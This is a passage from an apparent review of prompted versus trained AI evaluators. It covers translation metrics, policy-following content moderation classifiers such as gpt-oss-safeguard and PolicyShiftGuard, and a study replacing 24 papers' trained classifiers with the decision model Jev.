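The examples carried over to new languages but not to a new annotation convention. They helped slightly on the two MQM sets but hurt on all three ESA sets, where annotators mark fewer errors and many of the model's extra marks count as false alarms. A zero-shot prompt based on the ESA guidelines did best on all three, with 32.1%, 22.7% and 21.7%. Even two examples can therefore lead the model to follow a convention where it does not apply, although replacing them takes far less work than retraining a metric.

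The claim of expert-level detection also depends on how exactly the marks have to match. Under a stricter measure that gives credit in proportion to the overlap, the experts' F1 is about 40%, compared with 39.6% for ORBIT with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36.8% with Claude Opus 4.6. Models tend to mark longer stretches of text than people do. The WMT26 (2026) contest uses a version of this stricter measure.

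Prompted models are much cheaper than experts. Popov and colleagues estimate that marking 10,000 translations would cost about $48,900 with one expert per translation, $1,720 with the three combined models and $85 with GPT-5.4 alone.

### A new rating rule in 2026

Smaller models may be enough for some of this work. *CompactQE* (Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues) prompted open models with fewer than 30 billion weights, and these agreed with human rankings of whole systems better than traditional neural metrics and fine-tuned models did. The WMT26 organisers' findings, cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), are subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators".

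WMT26 changed the rating rule again, to a contrastive form of ESA in which annotators rate several translations of the same text together. One task was to pick out translations without any errors, which requires a threshold on the metric's score. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, entered a prompted GPT-5.4. They had only older ESA ratings for setting the threshold and could not know whether, or how, the best threshold would change under the new rule. They therefore looked for a prompt whose accuracy stayed nearly constant across a range of thresholds, passing over prompts that scored highest at one exact threshold.

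They had even less information for Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks and for which they had no rated translations. As a substitute, they added random errors to 1,000 sentences and left another 1,000 unchanged, but they warn that this is nowhere near equivalent to real data. As with the errors injected into agents' logs, a metric that detects these random errors may still miss the mistakes that translation systems make.

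## Classifying harmful content when the policy changes

The translation metrics at WMT26 had to handle one new rating rule. An evaluator that moderates online content may have to apply a different rule on every platform, since one site may allow a post that another bans. Platforms also revise their rules, so moderation is a clear case of rule shift.

The rules are also long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's moderation policy, 9,400 in X's, 10,600 in TikTok's and 26,300 in Meta's. Revisions can loosen a policy as well as tighten it. X and Meta have reduced enforcement, citing free speech, according to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026). A classifier trained on their earlier decisions would now flag posts that the companies leave up.

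### A policy in the weights or in the prompt

Traditional moderation classifiers are trained to apply one policy. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), developers collect thousands of examples that people have labelled under a written policy, and the classifier infers the rule from the labels without receiving the policy itself. These classifiers are fast and cheap to run.

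One of OpenAI's examples is a video-game forum that wants to classify posts about cheating. Suppose the forum bans posts that help people cheat, and its moderators label several thousand posts under that rule. A classifier fine-tuned on those labels learns to flag "Which aimbot still works after the patch?" and to pass "Cheaters are ruining ranked matches". A year later, the forum decides that cheats in single-player games harm nobody and allows them. The classifier still flags "How do I get infinite ammo in the campaign?" because it was trained on the old labels. The moderators have to find and correct the affected labels, probably add new examples near the boundary, and train it again. If the evaluator instead reads the policy along with each post, the moderators only have to add a sentence to the policy allowing cheats in single-player games.

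Any general language model can take a policy in its prompt. Developers have also begun to train models specifically to classify content under whatever policy the prompt contains, an approach that combines prompting with training.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion weights. The model takes a policy and a piece of content, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. It is a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss, OpenAI's general model with downloadable weights, and it follows the approach of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool by reinforcement learning, in which the tool tried out answers and training reinforced those that matched human experts' verdicts under the policy.

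OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares these models on three tests. In the first, each item comes with several policies at once, and a model gets credit only if it classifies the item correctly under all of them. The second uses a moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022, and the third uses ToxicChat, a set of real user messages to a chatbot. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Right under every policy | 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
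|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, before this training | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b, before this training | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |

All-or-nothing scoring lowers every figure in the first column and widens the gaps between them. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies each item had. If there were five and errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy, and 32.5% would mean about 80%. On the two public sets, the training added between 2.5 and 4.2 points. The first test is OpenAI's own, and the company doesn't say whether the test's policies appeared in training, so some of the 14-point gain could come from the model having trained on them.

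Results were less favourable in an outside test, *BELLS-O* (2026), where gpt-oss-safeguard-20b detected 71% to 99% of harmful exchanges, depending on the type of harm. Qwen3Guard, a trained safety classifier used in its strict setting, detected more in 10 of the 11 categories, and gpt-oss-120b, a larger model without policy training, detected more in all 11. However, these rates cover only harmful exchanges, so an evaluator that flagged everything would score 100%.

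OpenAI cautions that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its gpt-oss-safeguard, and that a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for more complex risks. It gives no figures for this comparison.

### Prompting or training?

For the gaming forum, using gpt-oss-safeguard is zero-shot prompting, since the forum supplies only a written policy. For OpenAI, making the model was fine-tuning.

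An ordinary classifier learns one labelling rule, P(y|x), while a policy-following classifier learns P(y|x, p), where p is the policy. The same post can appear in training with opposite labels under two policies, and the model can get both right only by using the policy text. Chat models are also trained to follow instructions of all kinds, so a policy-following classifier does a narrower version of the same task.

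A fine-tuned model can do what prompting does for a user with a new policy only if its skill carries over to policies that were not in the training data. A model that has memorised ten policies is no more useful for an eleventh than an ordinary classifier. Testers have to hold out whole policies, as well as individual items, to tell whether the model has learned the skill or memorised the policies. Two studies from 2026 did this with images.

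### Training on one policy and testing on five

In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, by Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), only the policy was unfamiliar. They built 62 pairs of nearly identical images by editing the harmful detail out of an unsafe picture, for example turning a weapon into a camera. People then labelled every image under five policies. Policy 1 allows everything, while under policy 5, which bans even a kiss, 59% of the images count as unsafe.

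They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on one policy at a time, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL). The table gives F1 in percent, except under policy 1, where it gives accuracy because no image is unsafe. Bold marks the policy used in training.

| Training | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
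| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| SFT on policy 1 | **100** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SFT on policy 4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | **73.7** | 58.4 |
| SFT on policy 5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | **84.4** |
| RL on policy 4 | 43.2 | 19.2 | 38.6 | **75.2** | 73.6 |
| RL on policy 5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | **72.9** |

SFT on policy 1 is an extreme case because every training label was "safe". The model learned to give that answer every time, which is right under policy 1 and useless elsewhere. The other results are milder than Piao and colleagues suggest. They describe severe drops on policies 1 and 2 after SFT on policy 5, but the model scored only 6.8 and 1.4 points lower than the untrained model, and its scores on policies 3 and 4 rose slightly. With so few images, differences of a few points could be chance.

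RL lowered no score by more than about 5 points, whereas SFT on policy 4 lowered the score under policy 5 by 12 points. When models were tested under the policy they were trained on, RL improved the score slightly more than SFT did for policy 4, but far less for policy 5. After RL on policy 5, the model scored 72.9 under that policy, slightly below the roughly 74 that an evaluator would get by flagging every image.

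The ready-made classifier QwenGuard-7B shows more clearly that a model can do well on its developers' benchmark and poorly under new policies. It scored 84.6 on that benchmark, against 57.1 for untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but averaged 32.8 on the five new policies, against 48.7 for the untrained model. QwenGuard also followed instructions less well: when asked to count the oncoming cars in a picture, it replied with a safety assessment. Piao and colleagues used RL to train another model on the same data. This model scored 71.8 on the developers' benchmark and 45.6 on the new policies, and it kept its general abilities. The training method therefore affects portability even when the labels are identical, although the RL-trained model still scored about three points below the untrained one on the new policies.

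### Training on many policies

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses policy changes by varying the policy during training. Its benchmark combines seven types of risk, such as nudity and privacy, with settings such as medical education and family entertainment. Each prompt contains seven policies, one for each type of risk, and an image is unsafe if it breaks any of them. A photograph with nudity may pass under the policies for medical education and fail under those for family entertainment. Almost all of the 265 test images are labelled safe in some prompts and unsafe in others, so a model can't succeed just by recognising risky pictures.

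Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon, and a majority vote settled disagreements. A program then applied each policy's rule to these facts to produce the labels. People who judged the test items without seeing the labels agreed with them 88% to 90% of the time.

Half of the test uses 16 policies from the families in the training data, and the other half uses 12 held-out policies. The "flips" columns cover pairs of prompts in which the image stays the same and a policy change reverses the verdict. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both prompts correctly.

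| Model | Accuracy, familiar policies | Accuracy, new policies | Flips, familiar | Flips, new | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 54.5 | 50.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.27 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3 | 69.9 | 73.8 | 70.4 | 0.16 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 86.6 | 61.1 | 79.0 | 50.5 | 0.13 |
| Llama Guard 4, fixed categories | 52.0 | 50.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 66.6 | 68.9 | 42.7 | 48.4 | 1.04 |
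| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 70.1 | 78.3 | 45.4 | 55.9 | 5.96 |

PolicyShiftGuard, the trained 7B model, was 19 points more accurate on new policies than its base model, so the benefit of training on varied policies carried over. But its accuracy was 16 points lower on new policies than on familiar ones, while Gemini's was 8 points higher. On new policies, Gemini was 8.4 points more accurate than PolicyShiftGuard. Song and colleagues rank their model first because they average the results on familiar and new policies. The two models would be equally accurate overall if about a third of the work fell under familiar policies. PolicyShiftGuard was better than Gemini at flips even on new policies, and about 36 times faster.

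Its training had two stages. In the first, Song and colleagues shuffled the policies' order, their names and the slot that each type of risk occupied, but kept the wording of the rules the same. A model that always sees the nudity policy first may learn its position and ignore its text, and shuffling removes that shortcut. Averaged over both halves of the test, F1 rose from 65.7 to 72.9 for the 7B model and from 64.6 to 65.8 for the 3B model. But the 7B model's score for flips under new policies fell by 9.7 points, so shuffling alone did not teach it to apply an unfamiliar rule.

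The second stage uses matched pairs of prompts with the same image, one with a policy that bans it and one with a policy that allows it. The training adds a penalty

penalty = max(0, m − [s(ban) − s(allow)])

where s is the model's score for "unsafe" under each policy and m is a fixed margin. The penalty disappears once the score under the banning policy is higher by at least m. Without it, further training on the same prompts cut the 7B model's average F1 from 72.9 to 59.2. With it, F1 rose to 76.9. More data did not help until the training made the model compare the two policies.

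### How policy-following models do elsewhere

Song and colleagues wrote all their policies in one structured style, so even the held-out ones resemble the training set. Tests by other groups are more demanding. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) ran two policy-following text classifiers, PolicyGuard and DynaGuard, on each other's benchmarks. PolicyGuard had an F1 of 87.6% on its own benchmark and 72.0% on DynaGuard's. DynaGuard had 75.5% on its own and 59.3% on PolicyGuard's. GPT-5.2, which was only prompted, scored 81.8% on PolicyGuard's benchmark and 76.9% on DynaGuard's. A model trained to follow any policy can therefore still do best on policies like those its developers wrote.

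Pham and colleagues varied the format of the content instead. They took 1,000 safety cases and presented each as a request, a reply, a conversation or an agent's log, then trained a very small classifier to give the same verdict in every format. Its F1 on PolicyGuard's benchmark rose from 4.3% to 64.8%, and on DynaGuard's from 56.7% to 74.9%.

The hardest test uses 4,000 ordinary social media posts from Bluesky, which Majumdar and colleagues labelled under the platform's policy. A thousand were a random sample, and people judged 2.7% of them harmful. Another thousand were posts that Bluesky's system had missed but that resembled ones it had already moderated, and people judged 35% of those harmful. Llama Guard 4 has a fixed set of harm categories, and Shieldstral is a policy-following classifier. Each appears below with its general-purpose counterpart.

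| Model | Policy supplied | Random posts flagged (%) | F1, random posts | F1, missed posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own | 11.5 | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 7.5 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4, general | Bluesky's | 6.7 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 34.2 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Mistral, general | Bluesky's | 9.7 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

Giving Llama Guard the right policy helped, but it still did much worse than a general model from the same family. Shieldstral's failure is more surprising, because its developers trained it on about 54 million examples and *Shieldstral* (2026) reports an F1 of 91.3% on a test of how well the model adapts to detailed categories. On random Bluesky posts, it found 96% of the harmful ones but flagged a third of all posts. The sample contains only about 27 harmful posts, so the F1 scores are imprecise, but sampling error does not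 explain an excess of some 300 false alarms.

Safety benchmarks often contain a large share of harmful items, which may hide this over-flagging. Shieldstral and the general Mistral model both scored 0.91 on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, 84% of which were harmful. On random posts, the best prompted model, Gemini 3.5, scored 0.60, while Bluesky's deployed system scored 0.22.

### The cost in computing time

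Reading a long policy and writing out the reasoning add computation to every verdict. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some of its recent launches. To reduce this, it runs small, fast classifiers first and sends Safety Reasoner only the content they place in a sensitive area such as biology or self-harm. OpenAI sets these classifiers to miss as little as possible, because Safety Reasoner never reads the content they miss. Sometimes Safety Reasoner runs in the background so users don't have to wait for it.

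The main difficulty for a social network is volume. Majumdar and colleagues collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts from March to December 2025, or roughly 2,600 a minute. In their tests, Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion weights, classified about 49 posts with images a minute when given the full policy. At that speed, checking every post would take more than 50 copies of their set-up, though text-only posts would go faster. Cutting the policy to the names and short descriptions of the labels raised the speed only to 61 posts a minute. Replacing the detailed rules with ten past decisions per label slowed the model to about 10 posts a minute and did not improve its accuracy.

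Written reasoning may not be worthwhile in a trained model. When Song and colleagues trained their 7B model to reason before answering, its average F1 was 64.6, compared with 76.9 for short answers. Reasoning raised an untrained Qwen model's accuracy on new policies from 54.7% to 63.2%, but it also increased the time per image from 0.12 seconds to 13 seconds. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a model that writes out its reasoning only for policies it predicts will be hard to apply.

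Other developers use a smaller model. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents an encoder with 0.3 billion weights that reads the label definitions along with the text. It has up to 16 times the throughput of guardrails with 7 to 27 billion weights, with competitive F1 scores on nine benchmarks. Operators choose from the tasks and labels it supports, which gives them less freedom than writing a policy from scratch. *BARRED* (2026) returns to a dedicated classifier for each policy but generates the training examples automatically. This avoids most of the labelling, but a revised policy still requires retraining.

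Decision models are also fast, but few studies compare them directly with trained guardrails. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026), filtering requests with the decision model Jev cut the share of harmful requests that a small chatbot answered from 73.2% to 2.4%, but raised refusals of harmless ones from 1.2% to 10.8%. The study did not run a trained guardrail on the same requests. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) includes trained classifiers, but its tasks are mostly workflow decisions, user intents and social-science labels.

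### Policies too vague to apply

A model that reads the policy needs a usable policy to read. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) reports that even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, which leads to gaps in protection or overly broad filtering. In March 2026, the company published ready-made policy prompts for six risks to teenagers, including dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods.

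In Majumdar and colleagues' study, models given only Bluesky's short label descriptions, which total 242 words, flagged far more posts than people did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers had to borrow some from Hive, the company whose software assigns several of Bluesky's labels. A classifier trained on the moderators' decisions could have learned those unpublished rules.

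An evaluator can also use past decisions without being retrained. The system in *Case as Judge* (2026) takes a vote among 16 stored cases. Its precision on hateful content was 88%, compared with 81% for a fine-tuned model, 65% for few-shot prompting and 51% for zero-shot prompting. The system still needs labelled cases, and after a policy change someone has to check which of them are still valid.

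Some posts have no settled answer even under a detailed policy. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 often gave the same Bluesky post different labels, one "rude" and the other "safe", with explanations that cited different parts of the same policy. Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision in each disagreement. They rarely agreed beyond chance (kappa of 0.27), and when the dispute was between "rude" and "safe", they preferred the same decision only 40% of the time.

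Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection, are harder still to classify. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general models and four moderation systems on 300 posts labelled by members of the affected communities. None agreed reliably with the communities' judgments, and being built for moderation made little difference. Only systems that took their policy from the prompt responded to new instructions. Adding explicit definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use changed the models' stated reasons more than their verdicts. The general models were GPT-4o and three much smaller ones, so newer models might make better use of the definitions.

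## Replacing the trained classifiers of 24 published papers with a prompt

Each comparison so far covered one kind of task, such as scoring translations or moderating posts. In November 2026, Šuppa and Kopčan published a much broader one, using 24 recent papers that had each built a system to label, score or rank text. They replaced each system with a prompted general model. The tasks include judging refusals, grading essays, classifying sentences in court judgments and finding attack techniques in security reports.

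### Decision models

Their prompted evaluator was Jev, a decision model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), describes it as "unstructured state in, typed probabilistic decisions out". The "state" is the text to assess, and "typed" means that the user fixes in advance what form the answer can take.

Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, describes three types of question. A yes/no question returns the probability that a statement is true. A choice question returns a probability for each option the user lists, and a score question places the text on a scale whose levels the user has described. To judge refusals, a user could ask a choice question with the options "full compliance", "full refusal" and "partial refusal", define each one, and might get back probabilities of 0.10, 0.15 and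 0.75.

Jev writes no text, which makes it very cheap. TypeSafe charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) reports that 346,009 requests cost under $10. In Willison's view, the drawback is that Jev gives no reasons. If it marks a message as spam, the user can't ask which part of it was responsible.

Jev seems to be a fair stand-in for prompting in general. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, reviewed 28 early papers and found no evidence that Jev's kind of output makes judgments more accurate than reading label probabilities from an ordinary language model. In Šuppa and Kopčan's tests, Jev matched or beat the published score for a prompted language model on 22 of the 30 test sets that had one. They also sent the same questions to decision models from Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft, and each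 model's results led to the same broad conclusion as Jev's on 37 to 41 of 45 test sets. They did not run a large model that reasons before answering, which might have done better.

### The protocol

Šuppa and Kopčan screened 18,201 papers from the main language-processing conferences of 2024 to 2026. They chose the 24 by hand before seeing any model's output, and picked 15 of them as likely hard cases, so the success rate describes this sample and not text classification as a whole. One paper had no test set that allowed a fair comparison. The other 23 supplied 46 test sets, all in English.

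For each test set, they kept the paper's split into training and test items, its metric and its label definitions, though they had to rebuild some sets from partial releases. They wrote one question per task from the paper's prompt or annotation guidelines, copying the definitions word for word, though some tasks needed several questions. For example, to assign codes from a list of 1,154 to medical device reports, Jev worked down the list's hierarchy from broad codes to narrow ones. Jev received only the label names if the original system had received only those. They never adjusted a question or threshold to fit the test labels.

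The prompt counted as a replacement if its score was higher than the published one or at most half a point lower.

### Where a prompt was enough

By this rule, the prompt replaced the published method on 12 of the 46 test sets. On the median set, it reached 86% of the published score, for about $0.05 per 1,000 items. After allowing for chance, Jev was clearly better on 8 sets, clearly worse on 30, and not clearly different on the other 8.

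The table shows ten of the 46, with all scores multiplied by 100. AUC is the probability that the evaluator rates a random true answer above a random false one. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label, while micro-F1 is a single F1 score calculated from the pooled decisions for all labels.

| Task | Possible labels | Metric | Prompt | Published method | Did that method learn from the paper's labels? |
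|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a statement true? | 2 | AUC | 96.9 | 86.6 | No |
| Is a chatbot's reply a refusal? | 3 | Accuracy | 87.0 | 80.4 | No |
| arXiv subject of an abstract | 53 | Accuracy | 79.0 | 70.2 | From a few |
| Role of a sentence in a biomedical abstract | 6 | Micro-F1 | 90.8 | 90.8 | Yes |
| Is life advice harmful? | 2 | Macro-F1 | 78.4 | 96.5 | Yes |
| A tweet's stance on a claim or topic | 3 | Macro-F1 | 60.7 | 81.2 | Yes |
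| Type of implicit hate | 6 | Macro-F1 | 41.9 | 60.0 | Yes |
| Relation between two named things | 352 | Micro-F1 | 54.1 | 89.1 | Yes |
| Attack technique in a security report | 737 | Top answer correct | 44.0 | 77.0 | Yes |
| Essay score | 9 | Weighted kappa | 20.6 | 69.1 | Yes |

The prompt succeeded on 5 of the 6 sets with two labels and on none of the 5 with more than 300 labels. The two-label successes are limited evidence, though, because all five were against methods that had not learned from the paper's labels, and four came from a single paper on fact-checking. On the only two-label set with a trained method, which covered life advice, the prompt scored 18 points lower.

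Whether a method had been trained on the paper's labels made the clearest difference to whether the prompt could replace it. The prompt replaced all 8 methods that had not been trained on them, but only 4 of the 38 that had. Two of those four were trained on only a few examples per label. The other two used full training sets, and the prompt tied with one and beat the other by 0.6 points.

Jev also did worse on tasks with long lists of labels. Its median share of the published score fell from 87% on tasks with at most ten possible answers to 61% on tasks with a hundred or more. In the security task, Jev had only the names and descriptions of the 737 attack techniques, while the trained system had learned from labelled examples.

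### A refusal judge and an essay grader

The refusal task comes from *XSTest* (2023), where people sorted 2,250 chatbot replies into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. The prompt scored 87.0 against 80.4 for XSTest's automatic judge, which was GPT-4 with a zero-shot prompt, so the result shows a newer prompted model beating an older one rather than a trained classifier. GPT-4 had particular trouble with partial refusals. Among one chatbot's replies to safe requests, people counted 21.6% as partial refusals and GPT-4 counted 5.6%.

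People could apply the written definitions consistently. The three annotators agreed on 94% to 98% of replies, depending on the chatbot, and settled the rest by discussion.

The essay task had no equally clear rule. In *DREsS*, Yoo, Han and colleagues (2024) collected essays by students learning English at a South Korean college. Each student's instructor scored content, organisation and language from 1 to 5, in half-point steps. The rubric describes features of an excellent essay, such as well-developed paragraphs and strong reasons, but does not specify how far a given weakness should lower the score. The instructors worked that out in training sessions, partly by agreeing on scores for two sample essays. Yoo and colleagues also note that instructors are reluctant to give low scores because they want to keep students motivated.

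A model can't get these habits from the rubric. Yoo and colleagues' own zero-shot prompt for GPT-4o reached a weighted kappa of 0.304, and adding the rubric's explanations lowered it to 0.259. Adding five scored essays raised it to 0.428. Qualified teachers also struggled to reproduce the instructors' scores. When five of them re-marked 227 of the essays, their agreement with the instructors was an unweighted kappa of 0.193, which isn't comparable with the weighted figures.

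The trained system also needed a lot of data. When Yoo and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the classroom essays alone, it reached only 0.466, little better than GPT-4o with five examples. Adding 6,515 essays from older collections and about 40,000 artificial ones raised its score to 0.691.

### Rules that the label's name leaves out

Šuppa and Kopčan named one main cause for each of the 34 sets where the prompt fell short. For 18 of them, the cause they named was an annotation convention not stated in the label's name.

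Their main example is the label "Incitement to Violence" in the implicit hate task. *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the data, uses this label for posts that flaunt the unity and power of the writer's own group or praise known hate groups and ideologies. A post celebrating a "white brotherhood" gets the label even if it doesn't mention violence. Jev read the label literally and gave it to 85 of the 900 test posts, while people had given it to 150.

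The human annotators had also needed training. ElSherief and colleagues found the categories too subtle for crowdworkers and hired three research assistants instead. They took the assistants through seven practice batches, resolving disagreements after each, until agreement reached a kappa of 0.61.

Unusually, this rule had a published definition. *SMARTER* (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé, 2025), the paper whose trained system Jev was replacing, included label definitions in its prompts. Šuppa and Kopčan's protocol copies such definitions into the question, yet they attribute the error to Jev being given only the label's name. If the question did include the definition, the error may instead have occurred because Jev, as they also note, sometimes follows an option's name over its definition. A user could test for this by giving the option a neutral name.

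Of the other 16 shortfalls, Šuppa and Kopčan attributed four to very long lists of labels and classed 11 as other or unclear. The last came from rounding. In that task, a virtual assistant turns the model's probabilities into a shortlist of what the user might want, and acts only if one candidate remains. The method works only if the right answer almost always has a probability above zero. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, and the right answer's probability was exactly zero on 1.8% of the items used to set up the method. As a result, every shortlist contained all the options and the score was 0, although Jev's first choice was right 92.6% of the time.

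The count of 18 depends partly on judgment. A language model drafted the causes, and one of the researchers checked them and changed 7 of the 34. They rated their confidence as high for only 5 of the 18 conventions.

Šuppa and Kopčan therefore tested the explanation directly by adding 65 sentences, each stating a convention outright, to the original questions. The sentences came from 20 sets of improved questions, which an automatic search produced in a later experiment with labelled data. Adding them raised scores by an average of 2.5 points, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 4.4, while the full improved questions raised scores by 14.4 points. Deleting the sentences from the improved questions lowered scores by 1.3 points, which could be chance and was about the same as the effect of deleting other text.

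Stating the conventions therefore helps, but closes only a small part of the gap. The conventions may matter less than the count of 18 suggests, or a sentence may be a poor way to convey them. The results varied widely between tasks. The added sentences raised the score for classifying the stance of tweets by more than 9 points in two of three versions. An essay grader's standard for giving a 3 is probably harder to put into a sentence.

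### What 500 labels added

In the second half of the study, Šuppa and Kopčan measured how far labelled examples could close the gap on 13 tasks where the prompt had fallen short. They used each method on the same 500 training labels and measured

share of gap closed = (score − prompt-only score) / (published score − prompt-only score)

For harmful life advice, the prompt alone scored 78.4 and the published method scored 96.5. Improving the questions raised the prompt's score to 93.1, closing 81% of the 18.1-point gap.

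| Method | Life advice score | Median share of gap closed, 13 tasks | Tasks where it matched the published method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 82.6 | 23% | 0 |
| Optimised questions | 93.1 | 72% | 3 |
| Fine-tuned encoder | 94.4 | 59% | 3 |
| LoRA on Qwen3.8-27B | 96.4 | 97% | 6 |

Calibration used 400 of the labels. The optimised questions needed 876 to 1,500 labels, including the validation set. Building each of the four methods took a median of at most $1.66 in fees or about an hour of GPU time, and the search for questions took a median of 11 minutes.

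The search for better questions works in five steps:

1. A language model writes several alternatives to the original question, using only the task's definition.
2. Jev answers each question for 400 labelled examples.
3. For each question, the program fits a logistic regression, a simple classifier that takes Jev's probabilities as input and predicts the human label. The question's score is the accuracy of these predictions on examples held out from the fit.
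4. The language model sees the four best questions and the eight worst errors, and proposes 20 new versions. This happens four times.
5. The validation set decides which question, or combination of questions, to keep.

The third step matters most. A question can be useful even if Jev often answers it wrong, as long as the answers differ between labels. One task is to decide which of two events in a news story happened first. Its original question included a long passage from the annotation guidelines on when to call the order "vague". The search replaced this with six short, literal descriptions of when the second event happened, such as after the first was over. The prompt became much shorter, and the score rose from 54.4 to 62.4. The regression presumably learned from the labels when to call the order "vague".

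GEPA, the general-purpose prompt optimiser, scores wording by the label the model picks. On the eight tasks where Šuppa and Kopčan tried it, GEPA closed 35% to 40% of the gap. When they gave it labelled examples and let it calibrate each prompt before scoring, it closed 66%, which was not significantly different from the result of their own method.

Optimised questions combine prompting and training, since they depend on a classifier fitted to the task's labels. On 6 of the 13 tasks, the prompt also shows Jev eight labelled examples similar to the item in question. These examples explain why refitting the regression on only 50 labels, with the questions already chosen, still closed 55% of the gap. On the seven tasks whose prompts contain no labelled examples, 50 labels closed none of the gap, 100 closed 10% and 400 closed 57%. Calibration gained almost nothing after the first 100 labels.

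The encoder's 59% was pulled down by the news-events task, where its training went badly and it scored 30.8, below the prompt alone. Without that task, the encoder and the optimised questions were within two points of each other in average accuracy, so the 59% doesn't show that the encoder was worse.

LoRA had the advantage of a far larger model, with 27 billion weights against fewer than half a billion for the encoders. Šuppa and Kopčan removed this advantage by comparing prompting with fine-tuning on the same model, Qwen3.8-27B. They fitted a regression to the model's answers to the optimised questions, and also fine-tuned the model on the same labels. The fine-tuned version scored higher on all 13 tasks, significantly so on 8. The search had tuned the questions for Jev, so questions tuned for Qwen might have narrowed the lead. LoRA might also have improved further, since it had only one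 run per task and was often still getting better when training stopped.

In *Modelling and Classifying the Components of a Literature Review*, Bolaños, Salatino and colleagues (2025) found similar benefits from a small set of labels. They fine-tuned models to sort sentences into seven roles, such as "result" or "research gap", and the best passed an F1 of 96% on a benchmark with only 700 hand-labelled sentences.

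The figures for the 13 tasks have some weaknesses. Šuppa and Kopčan looked at the test scores while developing their search on eight of the tasks. They then ran the finished search on the other five, where the median share closed was again 72%, though individual shares ranged from 33% to 106%. Three of the 13 tasks are separate scores for the same essays, and without them the medians fall slightly, to 22%, 69%, 53% and 96%. Matches with the published methods are also less certain than they look, because nearly all the cases where a method trained on 500 labels scored higher used test sets that the researchers had rebuilt.

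### Telling in advance

Šuppa and Kopčan could not tell from a task's description whether it needs labels. The prompt did well on some tasks whose definitions refer to detailed annotation guidelines, and badly on many whose definitions look self-explanatory. Unstated conventions would produce this pattern, because a reader can't tell from a description that it leaves out a rule. For example, the label "Incitement to Violence" covers praise for a hate group, which its name doesn't suggest.

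A task's description can be misleading about how well a prompt will do. Two tasks from the same paper both ask for the subject of a scientific abstract, but Jev was right 79.0% of the time when choosing among 53 arXiv categories and only 52.9% of the time when choosing among 19 broad fields. The trained method reached only 56.7% on the second task, so the prompt's low score there didn't mean that training would help much.

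Anyone with a new task therefore has to try the prompt and check its answers against some labels. Labels can also show when to trust Jev's confidence. This could be tested using accuracy on thirteen sets, and Jev fell short of the published accuracy on six of them. On three of the six, it usually reached the published accuracy when it answered only the items it was confident about, 41% to 87% of the total. This comparison favors Jev, because the published methods had to answer the hard items too. On the other three, all from the security task, no confidence threshold raised Jev's accuracy enough.

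A model may also score well partly because it saw the answers in training. The test sets are public, the makers of these models don't disclose their training data, and Šuppa and Kopčan did not check for this. Jev can also give different answers to the same request. When they sent the same 6,324 requests twice, 173 labels changed.

### The trained methods had the home advantage

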